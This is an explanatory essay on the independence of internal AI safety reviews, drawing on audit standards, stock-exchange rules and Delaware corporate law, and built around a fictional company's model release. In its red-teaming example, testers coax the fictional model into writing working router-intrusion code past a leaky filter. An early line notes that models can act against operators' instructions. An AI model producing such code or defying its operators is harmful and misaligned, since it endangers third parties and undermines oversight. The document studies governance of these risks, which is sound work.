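# What Makes Internal Review of Safety Decisions Independent

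## What is an internal safety review, and what should it be independent of?

In an internal safety review, a company's own employees or directors examine whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company, or release to customers. Developers of the most capable models run such reviews because these models can help people break into computer systems or work towards a biological weapon, and can act against their operators' instructions. Before a launch, the developer is often the only party that has the model, the test results and the staff who understand both. After the review, the company makes a safety decision, choosing whether to train, use, release, restrict or withdraw the model in view of its risks.

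Many developers set out how they take safety decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found it unclear who takes the final decision or who can veto it. This matters for how far to trust the people who judge a model's safety, because they may depend on those who want to launch it for their jobs, pay or information.

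### One release, from the tests to the board

Suppose a fictional company called Meridale has six hundred employees and a new model, Tern. Its research head runs the teams that train models. Its product head turns models into services and is responsible for sales. Its head of safety runs a department of forty that tests models and builds some of the safeguards. All three report to the chief executive, who answers to a board of seven directors, five of whom have no job at the company. The chief executive is Meridale's product decision-maker because he approves every release and is responsible for its commercial success. In another company, the product head might have that role.

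On 12 January the research head declares Tern's training complete. The product head has already promised it to customers for 1 March. Testers in the safety department spend three weeks trying to get Tern to do harmful work. They ask for help with growing a pathogen, set it to look for flaws in software, and try to talk it out of its refusals. Most of the results are reassuring, but with some coaxing Tern writes working code for breaking into a common make of office router in about a fifth of attempts, and the filter that should catch such requests misses half of them.

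Two of the testers write the risk report. The research head's staff describe for it how they trained Tern, and the product head's staff list who will have access. The head of safety acts as internal reviewer, the employee or committee that examines a safety decision. She reads the draft, orders a repeat of one test and recommends that Meridale wait five weeks for a better filter. The product head objects that a competitor's model can do the same and is already on sale. The chief executive compromises by releasing Tern on 1 March to business customers that Meridale has vetted, and in April to everyone else. The chief executive's office writes a two-page summary, which the board reads on 10 March.

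Nobody here lied or broke a rule, but the head of safety was reviewing a report by her own subordinates on a filter her own department had built. The man who set aside part of her advice also decides her bonus. The directors, whose job is to oversee him, learnt of the dispute nine days after the launch, from an account written by his office.

### Where the three lines model puts each person

Auditors have a standard way to divide up such work, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, describes the lines as roles. People in the first line provide the product or service and manage its risks. People in the second line have specialist knowledge of risk and support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports its findings to the board as well as to management.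 Despite their numbering, all three lines work at once, and one team can hold roles in two of them. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new version aimed mainly at boards replaced the earlier paper on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure.

At Meridale, the research head and the product head belong to the first line. The head of safety belongs to the second line as long as her department tests and questions, though her engineers who build the filter are doing first-line work. The chief executive heads management, which contains both lines, and the board is the governing body above management. Meridale's third line is an audit head, whom the board appointed two years ago and who has so far examined expenses, contracts and payroll, but never a safety decision. Meridale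 resembles the large technology companies described in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023). Most had internal audit teams, but these often neglected the risks of AI to society. Medium-sized research laboratories usually had no such team.

Schuett also drew an organisation chart for an AI company, in which a chief risk officer and legal and compliance staff form the second line. He advised against giving that role to technical safety teams, who rarely think of risk management as their job. Meridale has given it to its safety team, so its head of safety is subject to the limits of a second-line role. The IIA accepts that a company may let second-line leaders report directly to the board, and notes that statute requires this in some regulated financial institutions. But it says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting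 lines and accountabilities", because their support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. The head of internal audit, by contrast, answers primarily to the board, makes no management decisions and declines to vouch for work that the audit team recently did itself.

Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the 2026 version, objects that its definition of the second line is broad enough to include finance, information security and even production supervisors, since they all offer expertise and challenge. He would have limited the second line to people who report to management and provide assurance, meaning a considered statement to others that controls are in order. In his experience, risk managers mostly help decision-makers decide well instead. Meridale's head of safety does both jobs. She helps to get Tern released in a safe state, and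 she tells the chief executive whether it is safe. Because she has spent the winter making it safe, she has a reason to find that it is.

There is also little evidence that the model reduces risk. Schuett looked for good studies of its effectiveness and found none, only some on internal audit alone. Critics he reviews complain that second-line staff gradually adopt the attitudes of the profit-seeking staff they work with, lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. The second and third lines therefore describe jobs, and whether the people in them are independent has to be checked separately.

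### Internal review, external audit and government inspection

Meridale employs its internal reviewers, chooses what they look at, and keeps their findings private unless a law or a promise obliges it to publish them. An external auditor works for another organisation under a contract. Schuett notes that this distance has drawbacks, since outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to share sensitive material with them, and an audit usually captures a single moment. A government inspector acts under powers granted by a legislature. Meridale cannot choose or dismiss the inspector, and it may face a penalty if it ignores the inspector's findings.

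A reviewer who works outside the company is not necessarily independent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and writes standards for government audits. *Independence*, a chapter of those standards, lists circumstances that threaten an auditor's judgement, including undue dependence on income from one audited body, talks about a job there, and a threat to replace the auditor over a disagreement. An outside firm that earned a third of its revenue from Meridale might well have more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an employee whom only the board could dismiss. An outsider who could not repeat Tern's tests would also have to start from the head of safety's report, including any errors in it.

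### Independence, objectivity, expertise and authority

People often call a reviewer "independent" when they mean that she is fair, knows the subject, or can stop things. Internal auditors distinguish independence from fairness, which they call objectivity. The standards quoted in the Chartered IIA's *Independence and Objectivity* define independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to work in an unbiased manner, and objectivity as an unbiased mental attitude. Independence therefore depends on the reviewer's situation rather than her state of mind. Expertise and authority are different from both, as the Tern example will show if we suppose that the chief executive consults four people.

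A person can have independence, expertise, objectivity or authority without the other three. A retired judge appointed by the board for a fixed term is independent, because Meridale's management cannot end her appointment or change her fee. But she cannot read a capability test, decided years ago that no company should release such models, and can only write a letter. The engineer who designed the filter has expertise and knows its weak points better than anyone, but he works for the head of safety, wants his design to look good and has no say in the launch. A trainee in the sales office is objective, because she has no opinion about Tern and would report whatever she saw. However, she does not know what to look for, nobody has to listen to her, and the product head can dismiss her. The product head has authority, since he can stop the launch with one email, but he has a sales target, is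 set on shipping and has no training in the risks.

The Chartered IIA similarly says that auditors need both independence and objectivity. Without independence, they remain open to pressure from management. Without objectivity, they may bring their own bias to the work even when nobody interferes. A company can change a reviewer's situation by rewriting contracts and charters, but it has no comparable way to make her open-minded. This is one reason rules about review deal so much with structure.

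### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors face the same difficulty when they have to prove their independence to strangers. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires an auditor to be independent of a client "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor is independent in fact if it is actually free from influence, and in appearance if an informed outsider would believe that it is. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, said it required both because independence is a state of mind, which other people can generally assess only by observing external facts. The SEC therefore considers whether a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts would judge the auditor to be independent, as well as any direct evidence of bias.

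GAO judges appearance by what a third party would conclude if they had the skill, knowledge and experience to evaluate the auditor's work and weighed all the relevant circumstances, including safeguards. Without this test, "appearance" might mean gossip. Such an observer would not object to a reviewer eating lunch with the research team, but would object to one with a stake in the result. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme, who should not then audit that programme. She may be fair-minded, but nobody else can check whether she is.

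A reviewer's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. Suppose Meridale's head of safety owns company shares worth three years' salary, but they have never swayed her. She is independent in fact but not in appearance. Now suppose an outside adviser has no shares and a contract from the board, but badly wants the chief executive's good opinion. No document records this wish, so the informed observer wrongly judges him independent. Structural rules cannot detect the adviser's motive, but they can address the head of safety's shares. Those shares do harm even though they have not influenced her, because they make it harder to trust her clearances, which are the decisions the public most needs to rely on. Her recommendation to delay was easy to believe because it went against her own interest. Had she cleared Tern, outsiders could not have told whether she was acting on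 her convictions or protecting her shares.

### Seven conditions

The table below lists questions about external facts that affect whether a reviewer appears independent. Most come from GAO's examples of threats: outside interference with an auditor's appointment or pay, cuts to her funds, a power to overrule her report, placement within the reporting line of the area under audit, and self-review, in which she judges work she did, approved or managed. The question about free access to people, resources and data comes from the IIA's account of internal audit. A stranger could answer each question from documents. Each reviewer in the right-hand column fails the question in that row but would pass the other six.

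| Condition | Question, and where to look | A reviewer who fails it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who can hire her, dismiss her or let her contract lapse, and must that person give reasons? (contract, board minutes) | The chief executive can dismiss her at a month's notice without explanation. |
| Pay | Who sets her salary, bonus and shares, and does any of it depend on a launch? (contract, bonus plan) | The board sets her pay, but she earns a fifth more if Tern ships by March. |
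| Reporting line | Who assigns her work and appraises it? (organisation chart, role description) | Only the board can remove her or change her pay, but the product head sets her deadlines and writes her appraisal. |
| Access to information | Can she open test logs, query the model and interview staff without permission from the people she reviews? (access policy, system permissions) | She receives only the test results that the research head's staff select. |
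| Budget and staff | Who decides her headcount and computing time, and can that person cut them during a review? (budget, headcount plan) | She may run any test she likes on whatever computing time the research head can spare. |
| Power over the decision | What must follow when she objects: a delay, a written answer, a referral to the board, or nothing? (safety framework, release procedure) | Her objection goes into a file and the launch goes ahead the same afternoon. |
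| Absence of self-review | Did she design, run, approve or manage any of the work under review, and how recently? (sign-off records, project lists) | She designed Tern's filter last autumn. |

The sixth condition, though it resembles authority, belongs in the list because a lack of power can affect a reviewer's judgement. If she knows that the chief executive can drop her objection without telling anyone, she has a reason to soften it beforehand or save her influence for another decision. But power can also compromise her independence. GAO counts it as a threat when an auditor is a voting member of the management committee of the body she audits, since she then shares in the decisions she is supposed to judge. A head of safety who negotiates the terms of each launch with the product head is in that position by the third or fourth launch, because her next review will cover arrangements she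 helped make. A narrower power, to hold a release until someone above the decision-maker has answered her in writing, exposes her to less of this risk, because she can use it without taking on the launch as her own project.

Barring self-review also conflicts with the need for expertise. Perhaps five people at Meridale understand the filter well enough to find its faults, and all five worked on it. Excluding them all would leave the review to people who might miss the problem. One answer is to let them give evidence and have someone else reach the conclusion, though this takes longer. A reviewer can consult the people who know most and still be independent. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) notes that independence from management "does not mean complete isolation".

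Counting the conditions a review meets would be a poor measure of its independence. GAO tells auditors to weigh threats together as well as individually, because their effects can add up. A launch bonus may have little effect on a reviewer whom only the board can remove, but a considerable effect on one whom the chief executive can dismiss next month. Documents are also limited evidence of independence. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practices may not match its written safety framework, and a reviewer with every formal protection may still get no replies to her messages in the week before a launch.

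### Independent of whom?

All seven questions are about someone's power over the reviewer, so the answers depend on who that someone is. When one body requests an audit and another is responsible for its subject, GAO requires the auditor to be independent of the responsible body. For example, if a legislature orders an audit of a programme that an executive agency runs, the auditors must be independent of the agency.

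At Meridale the responsible party depends on what the review is about. If it is about whether the product team described Tern's customers accurately, the head of safety is independent enough, because the product head does not pay, appoint or direct her. If it is about whether the chief executive was right to release Tern on 1 March, she reports to the person whose decision she is judging, and her distance from the product team does not help. In a company where the chief executive leaves releases to the product head, a head of safety who reports to the chief executive would be formally independent of the decision-maker. But she would still depend on a chief executive who set the product head's sales target and may want the launch as much as he does.

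The audit head is more independent. The board appointed him and can protect him, so he could credibly examine whether the chief executive followed Meridale's own safety framework. But like every other employee, he would lose his salary if Meridale failed, and the directors who protect him owe their seats to shareholders. The company and its investors are responsible for deciding whether Meridale should be selling a model like Tern at all, and no employee is independent of them. An outside auditor whom Meridale chooses and pays is only partly independent of them.

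The people whose routers Tern can help to attack are outside Meridale, and most have never heard of it. An audit head who is fully independent of management can make sure the directors learn the truth about the filter. But if the directors want Tern on sale by 1 March as badly as the chief executive does, they have the same reasons to set that truth aside.

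## How do company law and audit rules decide who is independent?

Legislatures, stock exchanges and courts have spent decades deciding which company directors and outside auditors count as independent, mostly in disputes about money. They use two kinds of test. One is a fixed rule that lists disqualifying ties, such as a job at the company or a payment above a set sum. The other is a case-by-case inquiry into whether a particular person could judge a particular matter impartially, given all their ties to those with a stake in it. Anyone with the documents can easily apply a fixed rule, and the result is predictable, but the rule misses ties that nobody thought to list. A case-by-case inquiry can catch those ties, though getting an answer may take a lawsuit.

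### Fixed rules for directors

The New York Stock Exchange requires most companies listed on it to have a majority of independent directors. Under section 303A.02 of its rulebook, a director is independent only if the board finds that he has no material relationship with the company. Certain ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks. He is disqualified if, in the past three years, he worked for the company or a close relative was an executive officer there. He is also disqualified if he received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, excluding directors' fees and some pensions. The same applies if his current employer paid the company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years. Similar rules disqualify directors who recently worked on the company's audit,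 or whose own employer has one of the company's executives on its pay committee.

Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, has much the same test in its Rule 5605, with the same three-year look-back and $120,000 limit. Its limit for business dealings is different, at $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. That limit applies to a director who is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the other business.

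Any such cutoff produces odd results for cases near it. If Meridale's research head resigned and joined the board 37 months later, she would pass the employment test, even if the company still trained its models by her methods. The NYSE also makes an exception for interim chief executives, so a director who ran the company for half a year and approved two releases may count as independent once he steps down. Nor does a large shareholding by itself disqualify a director, because the NYSE is concerned with independence from management. That is reasonable when the board is setting executives' pay, since a large shareholder has good reason to resist overpaying them. It is less reasonable when the board is deciding whether to launch a risky model, because a launch may raise the share price while the risk falls on people outside the company, in which case the shareholder and the chief executive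 would both want to launch.

A stricter rule applies to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and its auditors. Every US exchange must enforce this rule, the SEC's Rule 10A-3, whose text is in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*. A committee member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company, apart from pay for board work. The ban includes fees to the member's spouse and to a law firm, bank or consultancy in which the member is a partner. A member also may not be an affiliate, meaning someone who controls the company or belongs to a business under common control with it. A person who owns no more than 10% of the voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as an affiliate. Above 10%, the SEC makes no presumption either way. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for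 Audit Committee Independence* explains that the ban applies only to current ties because the SEC expected the exchanges to add the look-back periods.

Rule 10A-3 also gives the committee the power to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports directly to the committee, and to settle disagreements between the auditor and management. The committee must set up a confidential channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate. Meridale's head of safety has no comparable powers, and the rule would not help her get them because it deals with accounting and auditing.

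The director test does not help in choosing among Meridale's staff. If Meridale were listed on the NYSE, its head of safety would fail the test because she is an employee. The audit head whom the board appointed would fail for the same reason, and so would the trainee in the sales office. The exchange wrote the test to tell outside directors from insiders. It correctly classes all six hundred employees as insiders, but it does not show which of them the chief executive could most easily pressure.

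### When is a director beholden to someone?

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have the most developed case law on directors' independence. The question usually comes up in a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Ayers v. Foley*, sets out how the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, examines each director. The court asks whether the director gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. If at least half the directors meet any of these conditions, the shareholder can proceed without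 asking the board.

Only the third question resembles a safety review. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a shareholder in Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue her over the harm that her sale of shares in another business had done to the company. Stewart had founded the company and held about 94% of the votes. The shareholder argued that outside directors would protect Stewart because they were her friends. One of them, Darla Moore, had been at a wedding party with her, and a magazine had written about their friendship. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these facts were not enough, even together with Stewart's voting power. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that a director would be more willing to risk her own reputation than her relationship with Stewart.

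A year earlier, in a case about the software company Oracle, the Court of Chancery had given more weight to ties that looked weaker. Shareholders accused several directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares on inside information. Oracle set up a committee of two new directors to decide whether the suit should continue. Both were tenured Stanford University professors, so no defendant threatened their livelihood, and after a long investigation they recommended ending the case. But one defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of them. Another, a Stanford graduate, had directed millions of dollars to the university, and Ellison was a large donor who had been discussing further gifts. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine was not satisfied that the committee was independent. He reasoned that people care about colleagues, old teachers and the institutions they belong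 to, and that a test of financial dependence alone would miss this. An exchange's fixed limits on payments would have missed it too, since none of the gifts went to the two professors.

*Beam* and *Oracle* had different results largely because different sides had the burden of proof. In *Beam*, the court presumed that the directors were independent, and the shareholder had to produce facts against them before getting access to evidence. In *Oracle*, the committee had to prove its own independence because it was asking the court to end a case on its recommendation. A company that asks the public to accept its internal review of a model is more like the *Oracle* committee. It has the contracts, bonus plans and emails that would settle whether its reviewers are independent, and outsiders do not.

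*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker. The Court of Chancery had found one too few directors lacking independence for a shareholder's suit to proceed, so the appeal depended on whether W. J. Rankin, a director and retired chief financial officer, was independent. Rankin had joined the company as an assistant to the father of the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and had worked there for 28 years. The Kruse family had helped raise money for a college building named after Rankin. Rankin had once voted against letting Kruse remain both chairman and chief executive, and the lower court took this as a sign of independence. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because voting to split two jobs is a much smaller step than voting to sue the man who holds them. Likewise, a safety reviewer who has won arguments with her chief executive about test dates has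 not shown that she would report him to the board.

### Delaware's presumption for directors of listed companies

Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) notes that Delaware courts used to rely only on common law tests to decide whether a public company's director was disinterested. In March 2025, the state legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of the Delaware Code. The law now presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested in any act or transaction to which he is not a party, if the board has found him independent under the exchange's rules. If the matter involves a controlling shareholder, the board must apply the same criteria to the director's ties with that shareholder. A challenger can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest, or a material relationship with someone who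 has such an interest.

The statute's definitions still make independence depend on context. A family, financial, professional, employment or other relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. But a director's independence is now harder to challenge. Under the statute, nomination or election by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director lacks independence, although power over appointments is among the first things an auditor would look at.

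Will's opinion of June 2026 was the first to interpret the presumption. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had awarded its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares over three years, after he asked for $60 million. A shareholder challenged the award and needed to cast doubt on the independence of six of the eleven directors. The shareholder conceded that five were independent of Foley. Three of the others sat with Foley on the boards of other companies and held small stakes alongside him in businesses that owned an ice-hockey team or invested in football clubs. One of the three was also a managing director of a private equity firm that had done deals with companies linked to Foley.

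Will held that none of this was substantial enough, singly or together. The shareholder had not shown that the fees or investments mattered much to the three men, or that Foley could take them away. Courts consider such facts as a whole, she wrote, but trivial ones do not become substantial by adding up. GAO is stricter because it accepts that small threats can add up. The opinion also limits the presumption. Will let the shareholder proceed against the directors who had approved their own pay, because they were parties to that decision and no independent body had approved it.

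She also applied the presumption when deciding whether a shareholder must first ask the board to sue, a question section 144 does not mention. *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness* (Ervine, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, found it awkward for judges to use one definition of independence for approving a deal and another for deciding whether to sue over it. But if the rest of section 144 carries over, the change could affect special litigation committees like the one in *Oracle*. *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* (Bouchard, Darby and colleagues) concludes that it is now materially harder to challenge the independence of a director covered by the presumption at the start of a case.

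Supporters of the 2025 law wanted predictability. According to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026), earlier decisions had exposed more dealings with controlling shareholders to the courts' most demanding standard of review, and companies could no longer tell which procedures would satisfy a judge. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, adds that officials feared losing companies to other states, along with the franchise taxes they pay. The fear had some basis, since Fidelity National moved its incorporation to Nevada the day after the shareholder sued. The law arguably helps prospective directors too, because they can read the exchange's list before joining a board but can't know how a judge will view a friendship.

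Opponents objected that the legislature was taking away part of the court's power to do justice in individual cases. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) records that academics raised this as a constitutional problem during the debate. Faruqi & Faruqi's *Dexit Averted* describes the law as shifting power away from shareholders who sue and towards boards, officers and controllers. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* expects more cases to end early, so fewer will reach the stage at which a judge sees the private correspondence.

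A shareholder of Clearway Energy brought the constitutional challenge. The company had bought assets from its own majority shareholder in April 2024. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a committee of directors whom the board had found independent under NYSE standards approved the purchase without a shareholder vote. The new law applied to this earlier deal because it covers past transactions unless a case about them was already pending on 17 February 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Delaware Law Alert*, 2025). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court reasoned that the legislature had changed the standards for granting relief without removing the Court of Chancery's ability to hear such claims, and that applying the change to past deals did not destroy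 any vested right.

The ruling settles that Delaware may use the exchange's list in this way, but *Ayers* gives a reason to doubt that the list is a good guide to impartiality. The NYSE's test concerned the directors' ties to Fidelity National, but the suit depended on their ties to Foley. Foley owned less than 4% of the shares, so the extra check for controlling shareholders did not apply to him. The presumption may be a sensible way to limit lawsuits, but it is weak evidence that a director would stand up to a particular executive.

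### Four directors under three tests

The tests give different results when applied to Meridale's board. The four directors in the table are fictional, and each has one notable tie. The NYSE column assumes that the board has found no material relationship, and the last column gives the Delaware inquiry without the 2025 presumption.

| Director | NYSE test | Audit committee rule | Delaware inquiry into Tern's release |
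|---|---|---|---|
| Manages a fund that owns 9% of the shares | Passes | Passes | Passes if the fund gains only as other shareholders do. Fails if, say, it also holds a contract that pays out when Tern's sales reach a target. |
| Is the chief executive's oldest friend and owns a light aircraft with him | Passes | Passes | May fail, above all on whether to discipline or sue him. |
| Is a partner in a law firm that bills Meridale $90,000 a year | Passes | Fails | Probably passes, unless the fees matter a good deal to her. |
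| Was interim chief executive until last month | Passes | Passes, now that the job and its pay have ended | Likely to fail on any release that he approved and might be liable for. |

In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a case about the games company Zynga, the Delaware Supreme Court treated joint ownership of a private plane as a sign of an unusually close friendship. If Meridale were listed, a shareholder would need facts of that kind to overcome the 2025 law's presumption in the friend's favour. Neither the exchange rules nor the presumption would apply if Meridale were privately held.

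The fund manager's case shows a gap in all three tests. Delaware law defines a material interest as a benefit other than one that goes to the company or its shareholders generally. If Tern's launch adds $80 million to the value of the fund's stake, the manager still counts as disinterested, because every other shareholder gains in proportion. Company law is meant to protect shareholders from directors who favour themselves, so it does not treat the shareholders' common wish for profit as a bias. In a safety decision, that wish may be the most important bias.

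### Principles and threats for auditors

Auditors' rules are closer to what a safety reviewer needs, because auditors also check work and report on it. The SEC's Rule 2-01 opens with four principles for applying its general standard of independence. The SEC considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, leads the auditor to audit its own work, has the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or makes the auditor the client's advocate. The rule also contains detailed prohibitions. For example, an audit firm may not keep its client's books, and the lead audit partner must hand over the role after five years. Deloitte's *Reports Under Section 10A* reproduces a separate rule, SEC Rule 10A-2, which makes it unlawful for an auditor to lack independence under several of these provisions, including those on non-audit services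 and partner rotation.

The third principle excludes employees outright, as the NYSE does. The international code of ethics for accountants is more flexible. It lists five threats, which can also be used to compare people inside a company. The accountant has to judge how serious each threat is, and then remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level with safeguards, or turn the work down.

A self-interest threat arises when the reviewer could gain or lose from the result. Meridale's head of safety has one if her bonus depends on a launch. She also faces a self-review threat over Tern's filter. An advocacy threat arises when she promotes the client's position so far that her objectivity suffers, which could happen if Meridale sent her to persuade regulators or large customers that Tern was safe. A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship makes her too sympathetic or too ready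 to accept what she hears. An intimidation threat comes from actual or perceived pressure, such as knowing that the chief executive can dismiss her.

Under this scheme, Meridale's employees no longer all get the same assessment. The head of safety faces at least four of the threats, and the self-review threat is severe. The audit head depends on Meridale for his salary, but he did not build the filter and the chief executive cannot dismiss him. The trainee did not work on Tern and has nothing to defend, but is easy to intimidate. The company could reduce some of these threats by moving the engineers who build filters into the product department or by giving the board control of the head of safety's bonus. Either step would leave fewer reasons to discount her report, though she still would not be an independent auditor.

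The scheme's weakness is that the reviewer or her employer often has to judge when a threat has become acceptable. Familiarity is especially hard to judge in oneself, because a person who has grown too trusting will probably think her trust is justified.

### What has to reach the board

Independent directors can't oversee a company well if they aren't told about its problems. Delaware law addresses this with a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments for patient referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or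 by having one and consciously ignoring what they learn from it.

Claims of this kind rarely succeed, because the shareholder has to show bad faith, which Will describes as close to intentional wrongdoing. Carelessness is not enough, and many companies also have charters that protect directors from paying damages for it. For two decades after *Caremark*, a board with some sort of compliance programme had little to fear from such claims.

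*Marchand* made the duty more demanding on safety. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. Inspectors had found hygiene problems for years and managers had received positive listeria tests, but according to the complaint, none of this appeared in the board's minutes. The board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had sanitation manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that these were arrangements for managers, and that the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor what was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

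Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed and killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors did not discuss it regularly. They said managers chose when to tell the directors about safety, and the board had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. Zurn also let the shareholders argue that the board had ignored a warning by treating the first crash as a problem of publicity and legal exposure. As in *Marchand*, the court was ruling only on whether the case could proceed, so it assumed the allegations were true. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

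Meridale sells AI models and little else, so a shareholder could plausibly call the models' safety "mission critical". Its board resembles Blue Bell's in some respects. It has no safety committee like the one on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and it learnt of the dispute over Tern only after the launch. The board could do much to meet its duty by making safety a standing agenda item, requiring that certain test results reach the directors before a release, and recording in the minutes that they discussed them. The duty requires a serious attempt to keep the board informed. A court would probably not insist on an independent author, so a regular report written by the product head's staff might be enough.

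It is also unclear how far the duty covers harm that breaks no law. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had used its product to get into customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. The shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but unlike Caremark's managers, the directors had not let the company break the law, and he did not find bad faith in the facts alleged. Blue Bell and Boeing, by contrast, both worked under detailed safety regulation. Meridale's shareholders would therefore have a stronger claim if Tern's release had broken a statute than if it had only been reckless.

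Officers have had a matching duty of oversight since January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled on a shareholder suit against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's. The shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing people himself. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather the information they need to oversee their own areas. When they see a red flag, they must deal with it or report it to a more senior officer or the board. They may also have to report a sufficiently glaring red flag outside their own department. Here too, shareholders must show bad faith. In March, Laster dismissed the claims against the company's directors, who had acted once they knew of the problem.

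Whether the duty applies to Meridale's head of safety depends on whether she is an officer. Under the Delaware Code, a company's officers are the people chosen as its bylaws or board prescribe, so her title alone does not make her one. The two testers who wrote the risk report are almost certainly not officers. If she is an officer, she has to act on a problem like a filter that misses half the dangerous requests, or report it to someone above her. She reported it to the chief executive, which would ordinarily be enough. If he then kept it from the directors, she would have good reason to tell them herself, but the duty would not stop him from cutting her bonus afterwards.

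## What happens to judgement when reviewers depend on the people they review?

A chief executive's power to cut a reviewer's bonus matters only if it changes what the reviewer concludes or writes down. Researchers have looked for these changes in pollution auditors, accountants, internal auditors and banks' risk managers. None of them studied AI safety staff, who draw a salary from the company they review and often own shares in it, so each result applies only partly to Meridale.

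### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, in western India, requires factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Under the rules of 1996, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 such factories, most of them textile plants. The researchers left about half under the old terms and changed four things for the rest. They assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, compared with the roughly 24,000 that factories on the old terms reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth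 of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also visited a sample of factories still on the old terms and found the auditors' reports very unreliable. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Many audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, so some auditors had presumably skipped the measuring and made up a reading under the limit.

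Across all pollutants, 29% of readings taken under the old terms falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new terms cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories on the new terms than at factories on the old ones. So more honest firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

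Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest factories. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories on the new terms than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's habits, with honest reports reducing pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. It issued closure warnings or had the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half.

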